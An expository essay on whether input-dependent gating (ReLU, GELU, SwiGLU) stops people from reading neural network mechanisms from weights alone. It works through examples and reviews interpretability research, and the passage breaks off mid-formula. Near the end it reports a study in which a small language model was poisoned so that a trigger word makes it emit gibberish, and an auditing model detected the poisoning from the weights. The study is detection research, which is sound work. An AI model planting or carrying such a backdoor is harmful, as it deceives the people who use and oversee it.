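# Input-dependent gating as an obstacle to reading neural network mechanisms from weights

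## Weights, activation functions and what it means to read a mechanism from them

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does some task well. Nobody has to understand the weights for this to work, so the result is a program that even its makers cannot read. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to read it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the field as studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

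Researchers study a network's mechanisms in two ways, which *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) calls activation-based and weight-based. Activation-based work runs the network on many inputs and studies its internal values. Weight-based work inspects the weights. Its strictest form is a weight-only reading, an account of what the network computes that is derived from its parameters and architecture without running it on sampled inputs.

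Reading weights is appealing because, together with the architecture, they fully specify what the network does on every possible input, as *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) points out. Watching a network on a million prompts shows how it behaves on similar prompts, but not necessarily on others. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) observes that developers and users keep discovering capabilities in large models, some of them harmful, years after training. If people could read weights, an auditor could look for a hidden capability without first thinking of the prompt that brings it out. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) also raises this prospect.

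The field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), so it is a little unclear what would count as success. By the practical standard in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), we understand a network's decision-making when we can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. Predicting behaviour on untested inputs matters most for weight-only reading, because sampling cannot guarantee those predictions.

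### Layers, units and transformers

A linear layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, and usually adds a fixed list b, the bias:

y = Wx + b

Each row of W belongs to one output and lists how much every input counts towards it. (Strictly, the map is linear only without the bias; with it, mathematicians call the map affine.)

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer is two linear layers with a nonlinear function φ between them:

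MLP(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The units between the inputs and outputs are called hidden units, or neurons. The pre-activation of hidden unit i is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias, zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, where wᵢ is the i-th row of W₁. Applying φ to the pre-activation gives the unit's activation, and the i-th column of W₂ determines how that activation contributes to each output. The function φ is called an elementwise nonlinearity because it acts on each unit separately.

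Today's large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer uses an embedding matrix to turn each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, then passes the vectors through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP, which works on each position separately. Both add their results to a running sum called the residual stream. At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the sum into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The MLPs are wider than the residual stream. In GPT-2, for example, the stream has 768 dimensions and each MLP expands it to 3,072 hidden units before projecting back, as *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes.

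### The activation functions in use

Three elementwise nonlinearities come up often. In the formulas below, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

| Function | Formula | Value at z = −1 | Value at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (rectified linear unit) | max(0, z) | 0 | 2 |
| GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) | z·Φ(z) | −0.16 | 1.95 |
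| Swish, with β = 1 also called SiLU | z·σ(βz) | −0.27 | 1.76 |

ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero. GELU and Swish do roughly the same but with a smooth transition, so negative pre-activations can still produce small negative outputs. All three multiply the pre-activation by a gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the pre-activation itself.

A gated linear unit (GLU) uses two separate projections of the input. For each hidden unit the layer computes two weighted sums, puts one of them through a nonlinearity, and multiplies the results:

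GLU(x) = W₂(σ(Wx) ⊙ Vx)

The symbol ⊙ means elementwise multiplication, and the formula omits biases. Replacing σ with Swish gives a SwiGLU layer, replacing it with GELU gives a GEGLU layer, and removing it gives a bilinear layer.

In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested these variants in a text-to-text transformer. A GLU layer needs three weight matrices where an ordinary MLP needs two, so Shazeer cut the hidden layer from 3,072 units to 2,048 to keep the same number of weights. After 524,288 training steps, the log-perplexity on held-out text (a measure of prediction error) was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.679 with GELU and 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain.

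*Prox* (2026) reports that gated units have largely replaced ReLU and GELU in language models and that SwiGLU is the most widely adopted kind, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. Google's Gemma models use the GELU-gated version, according to *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026). One exception is the Nemotron-3 architecture, which uses the square of ReLU. *Training nGPT* (2026) started from that architecture but found that SwiGLU gave lower training loss and recommended switching back to it. All of these models have public weights.

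### The easy case: a stack of linear layers

Without nonlinearities, reading a network's weights would be almost trivial. Ignoring biases, three linear layers compute W₃(W₂(W₁x)). Matrix multiplication is associative, so this equals (W₃W₂W₁)x, and the product W₃W₂W₁ can replace the three matrices. However many layers a linear network has, its input-output map "can always be rewritten as a shallow network", in the words of *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). Training such a network can still be complicated, but the trained network only multiplies its input by one matrix.

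Multiplying the weight matrices of a linear network can reveal what one layer's weights do not. Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden units, with h₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and h₂ = x₂, and that its output is y = h₁ − 2h₂. Multiplying the layers gives y = x₁, so we can tell without running the network that x₂ never affects the output. From the first layer alone, x₂ looks important because it feeds both hidden units, one of them with a weight of 2, but its contributions cancel in the second layer.

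### Attention without MLPs

Elhage and colleagues developed a method for interpreting transformers by reading products of their weight matrices. They used toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and left out biases and layer normalization (a rescaling step).

The simplest case is a transformer with no layers. It embeds a token with a matrix E and unembeds it with a matrix U, so the whole model is the product UE. Each entry of UE measures how much the current token raises the score of a possible next token. Since the current token is the model's only input, training can at best make this table match the statistics of pairs of adjacent tokens.

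An attention layer consists of several heads. Each head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights for how much every position draws on the positions before it and on itself, and moves information accordingly. Elhage and colleagues sort a head's matrices into two products, each of which is again a table of tokens against tokens:

- The query-key circuit, EᵀW_QᵀW_KE, gives the strength with which one token draws on another, before a normalizing step turns these strengths into the attention pattern.
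- The output-value circuit, UW_OW_VE, gives the effect on the next-token scores when the head draws on a given token.

They justify treating the two separately with a thought experiment in which the model runs on the same text twice, the second time with its attention patterns frozen at the values recorded in the first run. In the second run the scores are a linear function of the tokens, so the collapse of linear layers applies. The recorded patterns are specific to that text. In a one-layer model this is a minor limitation, because anyone can work out the pattern for a new text from the query-key table, which consists only of weights.

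The tables also predict mistakes. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the head cannot store the three-way combination. Elhage and colleagues found many such bugs by searching the expanded weights for large entries. They also used a summary statistic of the output-value tables to estimate that 10 of the 12 heads in one model mostly copy earlier tokens, though they did not regard the statistic as proof for any particular head.

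With two layers, heads can feed into each other. The main discovery was the induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. It relies on a first-layer head that passes information one position forward, which lets the second-layer head find the token that followed the earlier occurrence. Elhage and colleagues tested this account on repeated sequences of random tokens, which were quite unlike the training text, and the heads behaved as predicted. This kind of generalization is one reason people look for mechanisms. The researchers also looked at attention patterns on the opening of a Harry Potter novel, so their reading did not come from the weights alone. They later corrected a software bug in their diagram of how the heads connect. The main link remained, but the corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also relied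 on another first-layer head.

The same approach gives direct connections between distant layers. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so multiplying an early layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights. These measure how much of the earlier layer's output the later layer picks up.

Even the one-layer model is readable only in a limited sense. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each output-value table has some 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression. They say that the algorithm is no longer a mystery, but that the model is far too large to hold in one's head.

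Elhage and colleagues had much less success understanding MLPs than attention, and they called the absence of MLPs a major weakness of their work. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and because many attention heads interact with MLPs, less than the remaining third can be understood without them. Elhage and colleagues also explain in an appendix that one cannot linearize through an MLP as one can through attention, because the GELU is nonlinear.

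### Features and the units that carry them

A second difficulty with MLPs is that explaining them in terms of individual hidden units often works poorly. Interpretability researchers therefore speak of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular pattern across many units. A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

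Superposition is a separate obstacle to reading weights, because each weight connects units, and the units do not correspond to the features one wants to describe. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) attributes the difficulty of explaining single weights in ordinary models to superposition, and finds that in models with few nonzero weights, a substantial fraction of those weights have short explanations.

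The usual remedy is a learned feature dictionary, a list of directions chosen so that each activation vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. Researchers normally learn the list by training a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, on recorded activations. They can then restate virtual weights as connections between features in different layers, which are far more informative than connections between units. But recorded activations come from sampled inputs, so a reading that depends on a dictionary is no longer weight-only in the strict sense. The dictionary is also not unique, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) stresses, and *From Weights to Concepts* notes that similar training sets can yield entirely different ones. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) add that a dictionary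 describes which features are present but doesn't explain how the network forms them. Researchers have approximated how features form with linear and gradient-based estimates, but in the view of Pearce and colleagues, these come with only weak guarantees that they hold on other inputs.

### Language models as readers of weights

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues introduced another approach in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of small networks as text, and it could identify what the networks were for. It identified one that plays the video game Breakout from its 17,253 weights, without using tools.

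In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the study on new networks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, fixed grading rules and controls. Claude recognized all 10 untrained networks as untrained and named three of four Atari games, succeeding in 14 of 20 attempts. For small language models, it had the weights of the middle blocks and a Python session. It found the copying head, the kind of structure that products of attention matrices expose, in all 15 runs. When asked which language the same models had learned, it answered "English" all 15 times, although one had learned Python code and another Japanese in Roman letters.

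Ahmed tested the same model on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights and ReLU units, this time without tools. Claude found a real pattern in the output layer that separates vehicles from animals. When Ahmed reordered the outputs, Claude still found the grouping, but every pair of classes it named was wrong, which suggests that the names came from its memory of a famous dataset. Claude reported that it read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle, and Ahmed saw no sign that it traced the computation end to end. Larger networks also seem harder to read. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study by Liu and Yang in which GPT-6 Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably and did worse at 3,457.

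Ahmed's results come mostly from single runs, and they do not show why the middle of a network is so much harder to read than its edges. The ReLUs between the layers may be the cause, or reading the middle may simply require a lot of mental arithmetic.

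## The argument that gating blocks weight reading, premise by premise

Ahmed's classifiers don't show whether the ReLUs are the reason the middle of a network is hard to read. There is a simple argument that they should make it hard. It starts by writing a ReLU network so that matrices of zeros and ones contain all of the nonlinearity.

### The gate matrix

Take an MLP with one hidden layer and fix an input x. A hidden unit is on if its pre-activation is positive, and then ReLU multiplies the pre-activation by 1. Otherwise the unit is off, and ReLU multiplies by 0. Put these factors on the diagonal of a square matrix D(x), with zeros everywhere else. The network's output is then exactly

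y = W₂D(x)(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Multiplying this out gives the effective map at x, y = A(x)x + c(x), where A(x) = W₂D(x)W₁ and c(x) = W₂D(x)b₁ + b₂. Ye (2025) calls A(x) the "effective weight" matrix in *Unveiling the Training Dynamics of ReLU Networks through a Linear Lens*.

Every further layer adds one weight matrix and one gate matrix. With two hidden layers and no biases, the formula is

y = W₃D₂(x)W₂D₁(x)W₁x

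and biases again only add a constant term, as *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) shows for any number of layers. The gates in D₂ depend on the gates in D₁, because the second hidden layer only receives what the first one lets through.

It helps to split the one-layer formula up by hidden unit. Let wᵢ be the incoming weights of unit i, cᵢ its outgoing weights, and gᵢ(x) its gate. Then

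A(x) = g₁(x)c₁w₁ᵀ + g₂(x)c₂w₂ᵀ + …

Each unit has one fixed matrix, cᵢwᵢᵀ, and the input determines which of these matrices go into the sum. In a deeper network, each term of the sum is a path through one unit in each hidden layer, and a path contributes only if all of its gates are open. With two hidden layers of 64 units each, 4,096 paths connect each input to each output.

For GELU and Swish the same formula gives the right output at x, but the diagonal entries are fractions that shift whenever x does.

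### The argument

The argument that gating blocks weight reading has four premises:

1. With its gates fixed, a network is linear (or affine, if it has biases).
2. The gates change with the input.
3. So no single product of matrices describes the network.
4. Nobody can see which gates open, and which open together, by inspecting the weights.

If all of this is right, people cannot read a network's mechanisms from its weights.

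Researchers usually state the difficulty more briefly. Pearce and colleagues write that "element-wise nonlinearities obscure the relationship between weights, inputs, and outputs". In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) encounter it after splitting the weight matrices of a small language model into simple parts called subcomponents. They write that each hidden unit is "potentially a nonlinear function of all MLP Up matrix subcomponent activations", where the "up" matrix is W₁. They worry that the resulting interactions could be very complicated, and say they cannot rule this out.

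### A network with two hidden units

The smallest useful example computes the absolute value of a number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

It has one input, two hidden units and no biases. The incoming weights are 1 and −1, and both outgoing weights are 1. Two units can be on or off in four ways:

| Gate of ReLU(x) | Gate of ReLU(−x) | Effective slope W₂DW₁ | Inputs that produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 | all x > 0 |
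| 0 | 1 | −1 | all x < 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | only x = 0 |

The output of this network changes at a rate of +1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. But if we treat the network as linear and multiply the weights, we get W₂W₁ = 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, which would mean that the input has no effect on the output. This product is the effective map with both gates open, and no input opens both.

Multiplying the weights fails badly here, but the network is still very easy to read from them. The incoming weights are 1 and −1, so whenever x is not zero, the two pre-activations have opposite signs and exactly one unit is on. That unit outputs the absolute value of x. This tells us what the network does on every input without running it. The argument therefore doesn't hold for all gated networks. If it holds for large ones, something besides the presence of gates must be responsible.

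### What fixing the gates gives and leaves out

Fixing the gates of a ReLU MLP makes the network exactly linear or affine. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that if a set of inputs all produce the same activation pattern, the network is equivalent to a linear network on that set. In a transformer, one must also freeze the attention patterns, as Elhage and colleagues did in their thought experiment, and the normalization layers, which rescale each value by an amount that depends on all the others. Ye lists normalization as an obstacle to calculating exact effective weights. Bushnaq and colleagues are less worried about it, because the normalization in their model is nonlinear but can't express very much.

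A bigger limitation is that the effective map leaves out how the gates are chosen, which is part of the computation. At x = 3, the effective map of the absolute-value network is "multiply by 1". A network that simply copies its input has the same effective map. The two networks behave differently at x = −3, but we can't learn that from the map at x = 3. To understand the network, we need both the maps and the conditions under which each one applies.

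### From changing gates to changing maps

*Deep Representation with ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) stresses that the gates depend on the data and are not set in advance. In a first-layer unit without a bias, for example, reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the pre-activation. So if the unit has any nonzero incoming weight, some inputs open its gate and others close it.

There are exceptions when units have biases and inputs have a limited range. Suppose x₁ and x₂ always lie between 0 and 1. A unit with pre-activation x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 is always on, so it acts as a linear unit. A unit with pre-activation −x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 is always off, so we can delete it. Both facts follow from the weights and the input range, so someone reading the weights can look for such units and simplify the network before analyzing the rest.

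Strictly speaking, the gates can change without the effective map changing. If we flip one outgoing weight in the absolute-value network, we get

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

The gates still switch at zero, but the slope is 1 on both sides, so a single matrix describes this network. That matrix is 1, while the product W₂W₁ is 2.

Such cases are rare. In *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) study ReLU networks without biases. With one hidden layer, switching the gate of unit i changes the effective map by exactly cᵢwᵢᵀ. Finkel and colleagues show that if every unit has a nonzero incoming weight and no two units have incoming weights that are multiples of each other, then for each unit there are two groups of inputs whose activation patterns differ only in that unit's gate. The effective map therefore differs between the two groups, unless the unit's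 outgoing weights are all zero. With two or more input dimensions, almost every choice of weights meets the condition on incoming weights. The exception above does not, because its incoming weights, 1 and −1, are multiples of each other.

Ye trained a small bias-free ReLU network on handwritten digits, calculated its effective weight matrix for each of 1,000 test images, and plotted the matrices so that similar ones lay close together. Before training, the matrices for 4s, 7s and 9s were mixed together. After training, they were largely separate, and most digits had their own compact cluster. The 1s stayed in several clusters, which Ye suspects correspond to styles of writing the digit, such as with or without a bar at the bottom. The plot covers only one network, but it suggests that effective matrices vary in an orderly way. A modest number of them might therefore roughly cover a network's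 normal behaviour, though Ye had to run the network on images to find this pattern.

A network can have a readable description even if no single matrix describes it. The absolute-value network, for example, needs two slopes and one condition, which people understand easily. For larger networks, readability depends on whether people can work out the conditions.

### Determined by the weights, readable from the weights

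The claim that nobody can see which gates open confuses whether the weights determine the gates with whether a person can understand what the network does from its weights. The weights do determine which gates open for a given input. Atkinson's observation that weights and architecture fully specify a network's behaviour covers its gates too. In the first layer, for example, gate i is open exactly when wᵢ·x + bᵢ is greater than zero. People disagree about whether a person can get from the weights to an understanding of the network. The first point doesn't settle this, just as nobody learns who wins at chess under perfect play by reading the rules, even though the rules determine it.

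*Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to calculate what small transformers do, given their weights as input. With the calculation broken into steps, the model was right 99.0% of the time on transformers it had not seen before. (According to Ahmed, ordinary code handled the steps that involve no weights.) The paper concludes that the bottleneck was putting the steps together, not access to the weights. But this is simulation, which gives the output for one input at a time, and anyone can already get that by running the network. A weight-only reading should describe something about the network's behavior on many inputs at once.

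### Three sets of activation patterns

Whether a person could see the gates by inspecting the weights also depends on which activation patterns we have in mind.

A layer with m ReLU units has 2ᵐ conceivable patterns, since each unit can be on or off. *Convergence of Deep ReLU Networks* (2021) lists them as all diagonal matrices of zeros and ones. We can substitute any of these for D in W₂DW₁, but the network may never apply the resulting matrix, as with the slope of 0 we get by setting both gates open.

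A pattern is realizable if at least one input produces it. There are usually far fewer realizable patterns than conceivable ones. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) gives Nⁿ as a better approximation of their number for N units and n input dimensions. The weights alone determine which patterns are realizable. Finkel and colleagues prove that for almost all weights in a bias-free ReLU network, small changes to the weights leave this set unchanged.

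Finally, the natural patterns are those the network produces on the inputs it receives in use. Suppose someone uses the absolute-value network only on distances, which are never negative. Then only one pattern with a nonzero slope occurs, and the network's output always equals its input. We can't learn this from its four weights alone.

| Patterns | What settles them | In the absolute-value network, leaving out x = 0 |
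|---|---|---|
| Conceivable | the number of units | 4 |
| Realizable | the weights | 2 |
| Natural | the weights and the data | 1, if all inputs are positive |

If the claim is that nobody can find the realizable patterns from the weights, it is false in principle. It may be true in practice for a large network, because finding so many patterns could take too much work. The claim can be true in principle only if it is about natural patterns, because the weights do not specify which inputs the network will receive.

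The argument therefore shows less than it first seemed to. Predicting a network's behaviour on arbitrary inputs, the standard Sharkey and colleagues propose, requires the realizable patterns, and the weights are enough to determine those. We need data only for a short account of what the network mostly does. We can't learn about the data from a linear network's weights either, but that matters much less because the same matrix applies to every input, whereas in a gated network we need the data to know which maps are in use.

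### Gates that open together

Virtual weights can mislead when a unit responds only to features that occur together. Suppose that two features, a and b, are each either absent (0) or present (1), and that a hidden unit computes ReLU(a + b − 1) and passes the result on with a weight of 1. Multiplying the input and output weights gives each feature a virtual weight of 1 to the output. But the unit outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so neither feature has any effect alone. If a and b never occur together in real text, the unit never turns on, and neither feature affects the output through it despite the virtual weights.

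Bushnaq and colleagues needed data for this reason when they tried to measure how strongly their subcomponents interact. Their measure multiplies two factors. The first is how much two subcomponents overlap in the hidden units they feed, which one can calculate from the weights. The second is how often both are important, with large activations, at the same point in a text, which they had to run the model to find out.

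Most of the interactions Bushnaq and colleagues found were weak compared with a subcomponent's interaction with itself. Many of the strong ones were between closely related subcomponents, or involved a few subcomponents that interacted with almost everything. They had expected something like this. If one MLP both recalls which city the Eiffel Tower is in and does arithmetic with months, training should separate the two computations, because otherwise they would corrupt each other's results. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude and the study preliminary, and one of the model's four layers had particularly many interactions. Still, this is some evidence that a trained network can be simpler than the worst case, in which every part interacts with every other. It does not yet explain what the interacting parts compute. Bushnaq and colleagues say that requires knowing the functional relationship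 between the parts, which a measure of influence does not provide.

The weights also contain some information about the training data. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) trained networks to play simple games on a 10 × 10 board. If a certain kind of object never appears in a cell, training doesn't change the weights for that input, so they keep their small initial values. The sizes of the first-layer weights therefore roughly show where objects appeared during training. One network had learned a Whac-A-Mole game with nine holes, but its short training run used only six of them. GPT-6 Astra identified exactly those six from the weights. This works because each first-layer weight belongs to a known cell and kind of object, which is not true of deeper weights.

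### Superposition and interchangeable weights

Gating is easy to confuse with superposition, another obstacle to reading weights. Superposition affects what a unit represents, while gating affects when it passes its signal on, and a network can have either without the other. The absolute-value network has gates but only one input, so it has no superposition. A linear network that squeezes three features into two dimensions has overlapping features but no gates. If we know the three feature directions, we can multiply them through the weights to get the exact strength of every connection between features, including interference from the overlap.

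A perfect feature dictionary would therefore make a linear network readable, but in an MLP the gates would remain an obstacle. Bushnaq and colleagues designed their subcomponents to cope with superposition, but they still had to explain the interactions at the hidden units. Superposition and gating also make each other worse. When a hidden unit receives many overlapping features, its gate depends on all of them at once.

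The other obstacle is that different weights can produce the same function. We can reorder the hidden units by rearranging the rows of W₁, the entries of b₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way. In a ReLU network we can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 5 and divide its outgoing weights by 5, so the size of a single weight means little on its own. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and ReLU(5x)/5 + ReLU(−x) both equal |x|.

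Neither change affects the gating problem. Rescaling a unit leaves its matrix cᵢwᵢᵀ unchanged, and its gate still opens for the same inputs. Reordering the units only changes the order of the terms in the sum. There is also little freedom to change the weights without changing the function. A bias-free network with n₀ inputs, n₁ hidden units and n₂ outputs has n₁(n₀ + n₂) weights. Finkel and colleagues prove that, for almost all choices of weights, small changes to them can alter the function in n₁(n₀ + n₂ − 1) independent ways. The difference is n₁, one for each hidden unit we can rescale. Linear networks have much more of this freedom, because we can insert any invertible matrix between two layers and cancel it with its inverse. They are still easy to read, because the product of their layers stays the same.

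### Reading networks without running them

Goworek and colleagues report that language models have recovered a program from the weights of a network whose units behave like switches, which is evidence that gates alone do not make networks unreadable. The network plays Breakout, and Astra had written its weights directly, without training. The team asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra, separately, to translate it into Python code. The two models had the rules of the game and could analyse the weights with Python, but they were not allowed to run any layer on an input. This ban was only an instruction, but another agent checked afterwards and found that neither model had broken it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the team tested. The two models also described the same mechanism: two hidden units register the ball's direction of travel, four others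 compute the column where it will come down, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

The same experiments show that whether a reading is exact can depend on which inputs are considered. Astra's network has very large weights, so its decision units are always fully on or fully off, and the programs match it even on boards the game can never produce. Claude had written its own Breakout network with weights of ±3 in its decision units, and an exact translation of that network into rules holds only for boards that can occur in a game.

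Both networks are unusually easy to read. Astra's has 20,486 weights, but only 815 are nonzero, and it uses 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Training a network of this kind makes nearly all of its weights nonzero. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and gave Astra the weights, but no tools. Astra recovered the layout of the board every time but mostly missed how the games worked. In Whac-A-Mole, for instance, the player whacks a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action, but Astra thought that the player collected the moles by stepping on them. The layout is visible in the first layer, but the effect of an action depends on what the later layers compute.

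Ahmed's classifiers show the same contrast between the edges of a network and its middle. One of them sorted satellite images into six types of land cover with 99.57% accuracy. Claude correctly linked a "dark green" feature to the output for trees, but concluded with 70% confidence that the network classified photographs of animals and that this output meant "frog".

In another case, Claude looked at 10 of the 78 hidden units in a cat-dog classifier. It reported that the evidence for the classes was strongest in the top row of the image and fell steadily towards the bottom, which it took as a sign of heads and ears. When Ahmed repeated the calculation with all 78 units, the evidence peaked in the second row. Claude had no calculator, and Ahmed grants that following all of a classifier's weights by hand may be infeasible for any reader. Neither study compared gated networks with linear ones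 of the same size, so neither can show how much of the failure is due to gating.

Goworek and colleagues also tried the auditing task that makes weight reading attractive. They trained two small language models and poisoned one during training so that a trigger word would make it produce gibberish. Astra, reading the weights as text without running any code, identified the poisoned model in all 10 attempts. The evidence was a few rare tokens whose embeddings were trained in one model and seemingly untouched in the other. Astra never found the trigger word or worked out what it did. To find these, an auditor has to discover a condition that almost no ordinary input meets, and then work out what the network does when an input meets it.

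## Reading weights as conditional rules

One reply to the argument is that gating only makes the meaning of a weight conditional. In the absolute-value network, the incoming weight of −1 flips the sign of the input whenever the input is negative. This conditional rule is correct for every input. If we could restate a whole network as a list of such rules, an auditor could search the list for odd conditions, such as the presence of a trigger word.

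Reading conditional rules from the weights alone requires getting both their conditions and their effects from the weights. Researchers have tried to write such rules for neurons, for connections between learned features, and for pieces of the weight matrices. In all three cases, the effects are fairly easy to get from the weights, and most of the difficulty is in getting the conditions.

### Neurons as rules

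*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) explains that a neuron's input weights determine which inputs activate it, and its output weights determine its effect on later layers. If wᵢ·x + bᵢ is positive, a ReLU neuron with incoming weights wᵢ, bias bᵢ and outgoing weights cᵢ adds (wᵢ·x + bᵢ)cᵢ to the residual stream. We can write this rule from the weights and bias without any data.

However, the condition is about x, the list of numbers that reaches the MLP, not about text. To put it into words, we have to know what the direction wᵢ stands for. The unembedding matrix has a direction for every token, so near the end of a network we can interpret wᵢ without data by listing the tokens whose directions are most similar to it. This is less useful in earlier layers, where few neurons promote particular next tokens.

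Neurons in current language models are mostly gated, so each has three weight vectors. Leaving out biases, a SwiGLU neuron adds

Swish(w_gate·x) (w_in·x) w_out

to the residual stream. If w_gate·x is clearly positive, the gate is open, and the neuron adds a multiple of w_out when w_in·x is positive and subtracts one when it is negative. If w_gate·x is very negative, the neuron does almost nothing.

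Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, sorted such neurons into six classes by the angles between their three weight vectors. They measured each angle by its cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. They counted two vectors as roughly perpendicular if their cosine was between −0.5 and 0.5. The table uses "the next word is *review*" and "a verb comes next" as example directions.

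| Class | Typical arrangement | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | all three on one line, w_in and w_out the same way | If *review* is likely, make it likelier |
| Depletion | all three on one line, w_in and w_out opposite | If *review* is likely, make it less likely |
| Conditional enrichment | w_in and w_out the same way, w_gate perpendicular | If a verb comes next, strengthen the evidence for or against *review* |
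| Conditional depletion | w_in and w_out opposite, w_gate perpendicular | If a verb comes next, weaken that evidence |
| Proportional change | w_gate and w_out on one line, w_in perpendicular | If *review* is likely, raise it when a verb comes next and lower it otherwise |
| Orthogonal output | w_out perpendicular to both others | If two things hold, add a third |

Gerstner and Schütze classified every MLP neuron in 12 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen, from the weights alone. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of the neurons fall into the first five classes, where the output overlaps with something the neuron responds to. The share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons, the dominant type in the early-middle layers of all 12 models. In the last layers, the typical cosine between w_in and w_out becomes negative. Gerstner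 and Schütze suspect that the earlier neurons add related facts, such as "Dublin" when the text mentions Ireland, and that the later ones remove what is irrelevant to the next prediction. They had not yet tested this by removing the neurons.

Covering every neuron is an advantage, since the classification in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* covered only 1–5% of neurons. But 75% of the neurons in the Llama model fall into the last class, which tells us little. A class also gives only the general form of a neuron's rule. Knowing that a neuron does conditional enrichment, for example, doesn't tell us what it enriches or under what condition.

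To fill in the outline for six neurons of the model OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze listed the tokens closest to each weight vector, then checked where each neuron was most active in 20 million tokens of training text. For some neurons, the weights and the activations agreed closely. In one, the gate and input weights both respond to signs that the next word is "well", and the output weights promote "well". This neuron was most active on "Oh" in the phrase "Oh, well".

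This neuron also illustrates what they call double checking. Its gate and input vectors can be perpendicular and still respond to the same concept, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A small cosine between two weight vectors therefore does not show that their meanings are unrelated. If the gate and input vectors were both (1, 0), the neuron would respond positively to half of the plane. With perpendicular vectors, it responds positively only in the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive, so it can pick out a concept more precisely.

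A depletion neuron for the word "again" was harder to read. Its gate and input weights point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.72. Positive activations were common on real text, often before "meanwhile" or "instead", although the weights suggest they should be rare because they require evidence both for and against "again". In some contexts, the neuron also reinforced "again", contrary to its label. When "again" was a plausible but weak candidate, w_gate·x was slightly negative. Swish returns a small negative number there instead of zero, which reversed the sign of the neuron's output.

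The weights are enough to work out both effects for any given x, but they don't show how often real text produces such an x. The six neurons are also a favourable sample, as Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge. They chose neurons they expected to be interpretable, all from the last few layers.

### Adding up thousands of rules

Even if we had a correct rule for every neuron in a layer, we would not know what the layer does, because its output is the sum of all the neurons' outputs.

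One problem is that many small contributions can add up to as much as one large one. In a layer with 3,072 neurons, one neuron might raise a token's score by 5 on some input, while each of the others changes it by 0.1 in a random direction. The small changes would partly cancel, but their sum would typically be about 0.1 × √3,071, or 5.5, in size. If nearly all of them had the same sign, the total could reach 300. With GELU and Swish, neurons that are only slightly open are common, and neurons with pre-activations just below zero also contribute.

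In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tried ignoring weak activations in language models by setting all neuron activations below a threshold to zero. They used this as a baseline for comparison with features they had learned from data. At every threshold they tried, the learned features gave a substantially better trade-off between accuracy, the number of active parts and how easy the parts were to interpret.

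Rules can also combine into something that neither contains. Consider

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

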